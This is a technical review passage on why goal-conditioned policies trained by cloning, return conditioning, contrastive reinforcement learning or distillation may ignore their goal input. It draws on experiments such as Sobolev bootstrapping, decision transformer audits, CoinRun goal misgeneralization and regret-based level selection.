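One study used four simulated environments in which a robot arm rearranges cubes or handles several other objects. In one set of runs, the distance to the relabeled goal followed a geometric distribution, which favors near goals, and changing its parameter gradually gave distant goals more weight. In another set, the distance was uniform up to a maximum that increased step by step. Policies trained by behavioral cloning got much worse as training goals became more distant, even though the test subgoals stayed equally close.

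Policies trained with offline reinforcement learning, which learns a critic from the same recordings, declined in the same way, but less. How much less depended on how the policy learned from the critic and whether it produced actions from a Gaussian distribution or by flow matching. The bound suggests they declined less partly because the critic gives them a second source of information about which action suits the goal. This source is useful for near goals but weak for distant ones.

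Distance alone does not explain the results. Policies trained with goal distances drawn from a geometric distribution could still perform well, even though some of those goals were very distant. In a third set of runs, the researchers replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the goals with arbitrary states from elsewhere in the dataset. Every algorithm performed worse, although the remaining goals were ordinary ones from the same trajectory.

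At a junction where the relabeled goal is the corridor the robot entered, and both corridors are equally common, the goal carries 0.693 nats of information about the robot's choice if all the goals are genuine. Replacing a quarter of the goals with a corridor picked at random reduces this to 0.316 nats, replacing half reduces it to 0.131, and replacing three quarters reduces it to 0.032. The information drops faster than the share of genuine goals because the policy cannot tell which goals are genuine.

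### Sensitivity to the goal and to the state

Zhou and colleagues measured how sensitive the trained networks' actions were to the state and to the goal, using the size of the action's derivative with respect to each. They then computed the goal's share of the total sensitivity at matched distances between state and goal. This share fell for every training method and both kinds of policy as training goals became more distant, and it collapsed in cloned policies. Mixing in unrelated goals had the same effect.

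Some loss of sensitivity is appropriate for distant goals, but the share also fell for nearby ones, which should affect the next action.

Zhou and colleagues caution that sensitivity is only a local probe of the network and does not measure action-goal information. It is also an imperfect sign of whether the goal affects the policy's actions. A policy that turns left for any goal in the left half of a map and right for any other has a derivative of zero with respect to the goal almost everywhere, yet moving the goal to the other half reverses its turn. The goal's share of sensitivity can also fall because sensitivity to the state has risen while sensitivity to the goal has stayed the same.

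### Copying a short-horizon policy's sensitivity

An intervention gives better evidence of cause than these measurements do. Zhou and colleagues started from an existing offline method in which a long-horizon policy, the student, learns partly from a teacher policy trained only on goals a short way ahead. The student already copies the teacher's actions, on the principle that the right action for reaching a waypoint on the way to a goal is also right for the goal. They added a loss that makes the student's derivative with respect to the state match the teacher's, and called this Sobolev bootstrapping. The loss does not constrain the derivative with respect to the goal, because the student receives the final goal and the teacher receives the waypoint.

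The table shows success rates on simulated cube tasks, with a cruder treatment for comparison. That treatment penalizes all sensitivity to the state equally.

| Task | Original method (%) | Uniform penalty on state sensitivity (%) | Copied state sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging two cubes (cube-double) | 40 | 47 | 57 |
| Rearranging three cubes (cube-triple) | 4 | 5 | 30 |
| Moving one cube with two others present | 18 | 24 | 74 |
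| Moving one cube with three others present | 2 | 2 | 35 |

Every column used the same recordings, so the original method had failed to use information that was available in them. The gain did not come from the teacher's smaller network either, since success was 30% on cube-triple and 55% on cube-double when teacher and student had identical architectures. Copying the teacher's sensitivity also raised the student's absolute sensitivity to the goal, although the goal did not appear in the new loss.

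The last two rows suggest that the original student had instead learned to respond to all the cubes, including those irrelevant to the current step. The new student's actions were sensitive mainly to the cube it was about to move. The improvement may therefore come from ignoring distractions as well as from following the goal, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The experiment also tested policies that learn with a critic, whereas the collapse in goal sensitivity was worst in cloned policies.

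The same loss had mixed results when Zhou and colleagues added it to a related method that generates its waypoints with a learned model. Success rose from 21% to 47% in one large maze for a simulated humanoid, stayed at 3% on cube-triple, and fell from 81% to 59% on the single-cube task. The researchers suggest that poor waypoints can make the student copy a misleading sensitivity.

A distant goal can also help predict more than the next action. In *Goal-Conditioned Predictive Coding for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first trained a network to compress a trajectory, then trained a small policy that received the compressed trajectory, the current state and the goal. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze. When the first network only had to reconstruct past states, giving it the goal made little difference, with a success rate of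 30.2% with the goal and 32.8% without it. When that network had to predict future states, success was 76.2% with the goal and 10.0% without it, although the policy received the goal in every case. The goal's value in training thus depends on what the network has to predict. A location across the maze may be much more useful for predicting the robot's route than its next leg movement.

### Cloning what happened instead of what was asked

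Relabeled behavior cloning is one of a family of methods that Eysenbach and colleagues call outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning. These methods label each action with an outcome that followed it, then train a policy to predict the action from the state and the outcome. The outcome can be a state the robot reached, a description of what it did, or the reward it earned.

Eysenbach and colleagues show that this amounts to two steps. The first averages the demonstrators' behavior over all the tasks that someone commanded in each state:

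β(a | s) = Σ_e β(a | s, e) p(e | s).

The second reweights that average by the chance that the outcome follows:

π(a | s, e) ∝ Q(s, a, e) β(a | s),

where Q(s, a, e) is the discounted probability of outcome e after taking action a in state s and then behaving like the average. Training therefore starts from a goal-blind policy and departs from it only as far as the choice of action changes the chance of the outcome. If every action leads to the outcome equally often, as with the finished arrangement of three blocks, the result is the goal-blind average.

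Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the reweighting step produces a policy at least as good at each outcome as the average policy β(a | s). But the averaging step can lose more performance than the reweighting recovers. In their example with one state and two tasks, the final policies earn about 13% less reward than the demonstrators who followed the original commands.

Relabeling can weaken a cloned policy's dependence on its goal without eliminating it. Suppose a demonstrator is told to steer a robot left or right equally often and always turns as commanded, but the junction is slippery and the robot slides into the other corridor 20% of the time. The commands carry 0.693 nats of information about the turn, and a policy cloned from them reaches the requested corridor in 80% of trials. Relabeling replaces each command with the corridor the robot entered. The demonstrator turned left in only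 80% of the trials that ended in the left corridor, so the relabeled goal carries 0.193 nats. When asked for the left corridor, a policy cloned from the relabeled data turns left 80% of the time and arrives there in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials.

The problem comes from the data distribution, so a larger network or more recordings of the same kind will not fix it. Collecting new data with the trained policy and relabeling again can make the policy worse with each round. Eysenbach and colleagues propose a modified procedure that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

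Averaging across tasks is harmful when the tasks share states but need different actions there. If tasks never pass through the same states, there is nothing to average, and if they call for similar actions, pooling them gives a better estimate of the right one. The original commands are most informative in the states where tasks conflict, which is a reason to keep them, when they are available, alongside the relabeled goals.

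### Asking for a return

A return, the total reward earned from some point on, can also serve as a goal. A decision transformer reads a sequence of returns, states and actions and predicts the next action. In training, the return at each step is the total reward from that step to the end of the recording. When the model is used, a person requests a return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. In one test in *Decision Transformer* (2021), the network looks for paths through a graph and the return is the negative of the path length, so requesting the highest return means requesting the shortest path.

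*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the ideal return-conditioned policy. It follows the Bayes' rule formula that Lian and colleagues apply to instructions, with the requested return in place of the instruction. The requested return therefore doesn't affect the policy if the state fully determines the return, or if the return varies but does not depend on the action.

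Luck also weakens the effect of conditioning on a return. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, but the demonstrators chose the good action only 10% of the time. Half of all successes therefore came from the bad action. A policy that fits this data perfectly, conditioned on a return of 1, picks the good action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, whereas always picking the good action would earn 0.9.

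These results describe ideal policies. Wang (2026), in *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob*, tested whether trained decision transformers respond to the requested return in data where the state predicts the return to different degrees. The transformers predicted the genre of the next item a user would rate on the film site MovieLens or the anime site MyAnimeList. The return was the sum of the user's next 20 ratings, and the state summarized the user's earlier tastes and average rating. Wang raised the requested return from a low to a high value and recorded how much the share of each predicted genre changed.

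| Measurement | MovieLens | MyAnimeList |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the return that the state predicts | 50.5% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy of the top prediction, trained with the return | 22.14% | 38.22% |
| Accuracy of the top prediction, trained without the return | 22.00% | 38.24% |
| Largest genre shift when all 20 returns in the input change | 23.61 points | 0.26 points |
| Largest genre shift when only the latest return changes | 1.77 points | 0.02 points |

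The network ignored the request on the site where the state predicted the return better, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude that this was the reason. The accuracy figures suggest a more direct cause, which is that the return barely helped predict the genre. A generous user rates every genre highly, so even the part of the return that the state does not predict may have little to do with the choice.

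The MovieLens results also show that an input can strongly affect a policy while adding almost no information. Changing all 20 returns moved the share of crime films by 23.61 points, although the return had improved accuracy by only 0.14 points. Wang attributes much of this shift to the artificial input, in which every past step has the same return. When the network was trained on returns shuffled within each user's record, the shift fell to 2.08 points.

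The earlier returns may be unnecessary. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that they differ from the latest return only by rewards already received, which do not help in choosing the next action once the past observations and actions are known. A user who changes only the latest return therefore leaves 19 others in the input that contradict it.

Decision transformers often follow the requested return poorly when controlling simulated robots. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, compared several versions and found large gaps between the requested and earned returns. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the requested return made almost no difference. They did not measure how well the state predicted the return, so the result does not show whether redundancy was the cause.

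Other experiments suggest that the network's design is at least part of the cause. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained a decision transformer on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot with widely varying returns. It earned far more than every return they requested, and its first attention layer gave most of its weight to states and little to returns. They redesigned the network so that a separate attention step reads only the returns. Trained on the same data, the new network cut the gap between requested and actual return by 54.9% on simulated robots and by 34.4% on Atari games, so the data contained information about returns that the original design had not used.

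*Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared designs by replacing the return with zeros at test time. On recordings of a hopping robot, the score fell only slightly for an ordinary decision transformer, but by more than 40% for a network that mixes its inputs with short convolution filters instead of attention.

An unchanged score is weaker evidence than these tests that a policy ignores its goal. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) adds a return input to a transformer that learns from recordings of many tasks, and reports nearly identical scores with and without it on continuous-control tasks. The paper suggests that the model ignores the return because the tasks have different reward scales, so the same number means different things in each. But the experiments always requested the highest possible return, so the scores do not show whether a lower request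 would have changed the behavior.

Ignoring the requested return can even help when it is higher than any in the training data. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies with such requests. A decision transformer still performed well, while a simpler network that takes the state and return together often got much worse. They suspected that attention let the transformer ignore an unfamiliar return, so they built a version that combines each return and its state in one token. Its performance followed the requested return closely and dropped quickly once the request went beyond the data.

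## Reinforcement learning and distillation

Relabeling changes the goal paired with a recorded action, but a cloned policy still learns to copy that action. Reinforcement learning instead scores an action by how well it serves the goal, so the same turn at the same junction can earn a reward under one goal and none under another. The policy can therefore train on pairs of states and goals that no demonstrator acted on. It may still ignore its goal, because the reward may be the same whether it follows the goal or a cue that always accompanies it.

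### One state, two rankings

Let Q(s, a, g) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s when the goal is g. A policy that reads the goal can choose the best action for each goal. A goal-blind policy has to choose one action per state, and the best it can do is the action with the highest average over the goals that occur there. Reading the goal therefore raises the expected reward by

average over s and g of max_a Q(s, a, g) − average over s of max_a Q̄(s, a),

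where Q̄(s, a) is the average of Q(s, a, g) over the goals that occur in state s.

Suppose the robot at the junction with colored walls gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal corridor and 0 otherwise. A policy that uses the goal averages 1, and one that follows the wall color averages c, the fraction of episodes in which color and goal agree, so using the goal gains 1 − c. If color and goal always agree, the gain is zero, as in cloning. But in reinforcement learning, the experimenter can draw the goal at random for each episode, regardless of wall color. This makes both c and the gain 0.5, and nobody has to demonstrate the new combinations of color and goal.

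Offline training cannot try out the new combinations, so a critic has to estimate what each action would achieve. If every recorded robot turned left at red walls, the critic has no data on right turns there, and its ranking of actions for the goal "right" is a guess. The recordings must contain both turns at red walls, but the robots could have chosen them at random. Cloning needs several goals per state, each with its own action, whereas a critic needs several actions per state and can learn afterwards which goals they serve.

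### Drawing states and goals independently

Contrastive reinforcement learning applies this idea directly. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic f(s, a, g) to tell whether g is a state that the robot reached later in the same trajectory or a state from elsewhere in the data. The ideal critic is

f*(s, a, g) = ln [p(g | s, a) / p(g)],

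where p(g | s, a) is the probability of reaching g after taking action a in state s, with less weight on later times, and p(g) is how common g is overall. Since p(g) is the same for every action, the critic ranks actions by how likely they are to lead to the goal.

The policy then learns to choose actions with high scores. Its training objective is to maximize

E[f(s, a, g)], with s drawn from p(s), g drawn from p(g) and a from π(a | s, g).

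Training draws the state and the goal separately from the same store of past experience, so the policy cannot predict from the state which goal it will receive.

Suppose a robot that turns into a corridor is there later 90% of the time and in the other corridor 10% of the time, and that both corridors are equally common in the data. The ideal critic gives these scores at either wall color:

| Goal | Score for turning left | Score for turning right |
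|---|---|---|
| Left corridor | 0.588 | −1.609 |
| Right corridor | −1.609 | 0.588 |

When goals are drawn independently of the state, a policy that ignores the goal gets an average critic score of −0.511 whichever way it turns, while one that uses the goal averages 0.588, a gain of 1.10. If each goal instead comes from the state's own trajectory, and the recorded robots turned left at 90% of red walls and right at 90% of blue ones, the goal at a red wall is the left corridor 82% of the time. A policy that always turns left there averages 0.192, so using the goal gains only 0.40. The critic is the same in both cases, so the smaller gain comes from how the goals are drawn.

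Maximizing a score also avoids a weakness of cloning, which reproduces the proportions of actions in the data. On the slippery junction, a policy that maximizes the ideal critic always turns toward the requested corridor and reaches it in 80% of trials, compared with 68% for a policy cloned from relabeled goals.

The action-goal information still matters, but now for the critic. The average of f* over states, actions and the goals that followed them is I(S,A;G), which the chain rule splits into I(S;G) + I(A;G|S). The second term measures how much the action helps predict the outcome once the state is known. If it is zero, the action input can't improve the critic's predictions, so the critic can score all actions alike and give the policy no guidance. If it is small but positive, the ideal critic still ranks the actions correctly, but a real network's errors may be larger than the differences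 between their scores.

### Do independent goals help in practice?

In theory, the choice of goals for this objective does not affect the best policy, as long as every goal has some chance of appearing. In practice, Eysenbach and colleagues found that goals from the same trajectory consistently gave poor results, a mixture of these and random goals did much better, and random goals alone seemed to do best. They suggest that later states in a trajectory may be too easy as goals. Redundancy would produce the same ranking, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it measured success, not whether swapping the goal changed the action.

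*Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), which introduces a fast set of simulated tasks for this kind of training, reports the opposite. Its policy objective has a setting for how often a goal comes from outside the state's own trajectory, and performance was better when none did. Independent goals are not always necessary, perhaps because the trajectories an agent collects while pursuing many goals already pass through similar states on the way to different places. Neither paper tests this explanation.

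Cloning can also learn to use the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues compared methods on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. On the two versions of the largest maze, cloning without a goal scored 0.0 both times, cloning with relabeled goals scored 32.4 and 36.9, and contrastive learning with two critics and an added cloning term scored 41.6 and 49.3. Adding the goal raised the scores more than adding the critics did.

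### Why unrelated goals can weaken goal use

Zhou and colleagues found that mixing unrelated goals into offline training made every algorithm less sensitive to the goal and less successful. Drawing goals independently of the state helped in the contrastive experiments, although it seems to be the same operation. The difference is whether the action that the loss favors changes with the goal.

Behavioral cloning does not teach a policy to use its goal input when the training goals are chosen independently of the recorded actions. Suppose a recorded robot turned left at a red wall and training pairs that step with the goal "right corridor". Cloning then teaches the policy to turn left when asked for the right corridor. Because the goal is unrelated to the recorded action, I(A;G|S), the mutual information between action and goal given the state, is zero.

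Many offline reinforcement learning methods keep part of this problem. One common kind, advantage-weighted regression, maximizes

exp(α · advantage(s, a, g)) · ln π(a | s, g),

where a is still the recorded action and the advantage measures how much better than average that action is for the goal. Changing the goal changes the weight of the example but not the action it teaches. If the data contain many visits to the same state with different actions, the weights can favor a different action for each goal. But a camera image rarely occurs twice, so the network must learn this by generalizing across similar images.

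Some methods add a cloning term to an objective like the contrastive one. If the goal is unrelated to the recorded action, the critic may score a right turn higher while the cloning term rewards the recorded left turn. Random goals are often far away, and the critic's scores for distant goals differ little between actions, so the cloning term can easily outweigh them. The offline version of contrastive learning has such a term, and Eysenbach and colleagues switched from random goals to goals from the same trajectory in that version. They don't explain the switch, but random goals would have trained the policy to take recorded actions that didn't lead to the goal.

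### CoinRun: when the reward cannot tell the difference

A reward that depends on the goal does not help a policy learn to pursue that goal if another rule earns just as much. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, where it starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. They trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, in which the obstacles varied widely but the coin was always at the end. Running to the end therefore earned the full reward every time, and the agent kept doing so when the coin was moved.

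*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an online account of the project, suggests that the agent learned this rule because it is simple in terms of actions, since the agent only has to move as far right as possible. This explanation resembles the one for two inputs that predict an action equally well, where the network's inductive biases determine which one it uses.

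The critic also ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates on 950 images with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall. This suggests that the policy was not simply following the critic's values. A critic does not prevent a policy from ignoring its goal if the critic learned its values from levels where the goal was redundant.

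Success rates understate this failure because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Because an agent can reach the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would do so.

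They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in up to 20% of levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and more randomization reduced this further. A commenter on the online account read the plot as a threefold reduction at 2%, and noted that agents also died or got stuck more often.

The coin in CoinRun is a visible object, not a command, so the experiment cannot show that a goal input has no effect on behavior. But the same problem with reward arises at the junction. When c = 1, a robot that follows the wall color earns the full reward under every command it receives in training, so rewarding it for obeying the command does not train it to use the command. The 2% figure transfers less well, because a command reaches the network through a separate input, and the network may learn from that input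 faster or slower than from a coin in an image.

### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this problem by comparing the true goal, such as reaching a piece of cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually lies. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than a constant C. For a policy that receives a command, conflict cases play the role of distinguishing levels.

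Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average return is within some margin ε of the best. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, one of the policies within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly. If a share β of the levels is distinguishing after deployment, that policy falls short of the best by more than βC. At the junction, where α is 1 − c, a margin of 0.01 would let a robot follow the color whenever c is 0.99 or more.

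The theorem proves only that training could end at such a policy. Whether it does depends on the network and the training method, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the mathematics and study in experiments. They trained agents in three kinds of maze with α at 0%, at 100%, and at values between 0.001% and 10%.

| Environment | What the true goal usually coincided with | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
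|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys, which open the rewarded chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still moved competently through the maze but pursued the proxy. Training for much longer made only a slight difference in the dish environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the CoinRun result shows that 2% prevents the failure, but Langosco and colleagues report a large reduction, not full prevention. Even so, the required share clearly differs between tasks.

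Factors other than the total share also matter. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the cheese lay within a region around the top-right corner. As the region grew, the agents found cheese outside it more often, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

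Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the current policy earns there. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is not, so an adversary that looks for high regret will choose the levels that expose the proxy. Their second theorem shows that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable loses at most ε on any mixture of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were originally. The theorem assumes that the adversary can find or create those levels and that the reward is reliable in them.

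In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested found the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. The strongest version, which computed the best return exactly and kept editing the levels it had found, worked at every positive share of distinguishing levels in all three environments. But when the same method had to estimate the best return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the environment with keys and chests. Regret-based methods can make rare distinguishing levels common, but if there are none to start with, they can help only if the edits can create some.

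### Copying a teacher that takes goals

Distillation trains one policy, the student, to copy another, the teacher. The teacher may be a slow search procedure that compares many possible action sequences for each goal, or a larger network. Distillation resembles cloning because the student imitates, but the teacher can often answer for any state and goal that someone chooses. The student minimizes

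E[KL(π_T(· | s, g) ‖ π_S(· | s, g))],

where π_T is the teacher, π_S is the student and the average runs over the chosen pairs of s and g.

If the pairs are independent, the action-goal information in the student's training data equals the average KL divergence of the teacher's policy from that policy averaged over goals. It is zero only if the teacher ignores the goal in those states. At the junction, a teacher that follows its goal would choose "left" and "right" equally often at each wall color, and the student would gain 0.693 nats by using the goal. This is true even for a teacher trained on data with c = 1, if it somehow learned to follow its goal.

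If the student instead learns from the teacher's recorded trajectories, the goal can become redundant again. When the teacher received only "left" at red walls, the recordings contain no conflict cases, however well the teacher would have handled them. Recording the teacher's full action probabilities does not help, because those probabilities are for that one goal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that stored trajectories can be filtered and rebalanced but cover only the histories the teacher produced. Rebalancing could therefore make existing conflict cases more common but could not add any.

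A third option is to let the student act and ask the teacher what it would do in each state the student reaches. *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts* (2022) describes this method, known as DAgger, as a way to reduce the mismatch between the states in training and those the student meets. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models, between training the student on text the teacher began and on text the student began.

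DAgger should help with some kinds of redundancy between the goal and other inputs, but not others. Suppose a student ignores its goal and continues whatever turn it has started. If it starts to turn left when the goal is "right", the teacher will tell it to turn back. This creates an example where the turn and the goal conflict, which the teacher's own drives never contain. But if the student follows the wall color, and the color always agrees with the goal, it makes no mistakes for the teacher to correct. Only drawing a different goal for the same wall would reveal that it ignores the goal.

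These predictions come from reasoning about the loss. No experiment appears to have compared how students of the same goal-conditioned teacher respond to swapped goals when some are trained on independent pairs and others on the teacher's own trajectories.

The closest test is the original form of the method that Zhou and colleagues improved by copying the teacher's sensitivity to the state. In that form, the teacher's goal is a waypoint from the same recording as the state, and the student also learns from recorded actions by weighted cloning. Changing the student's goal changes how much weight the example gets, but the teacher still receives the same waypoint and so supplies the same action. The student remained insensitive to both near and distant goals.

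That result fits the argument, but the weighted cloning could also have caused the policy to ignore its goal. The related method with a learned waypoint model generates each waypoint from both the state and the final goal, so the teacher's output can change when the goal does.
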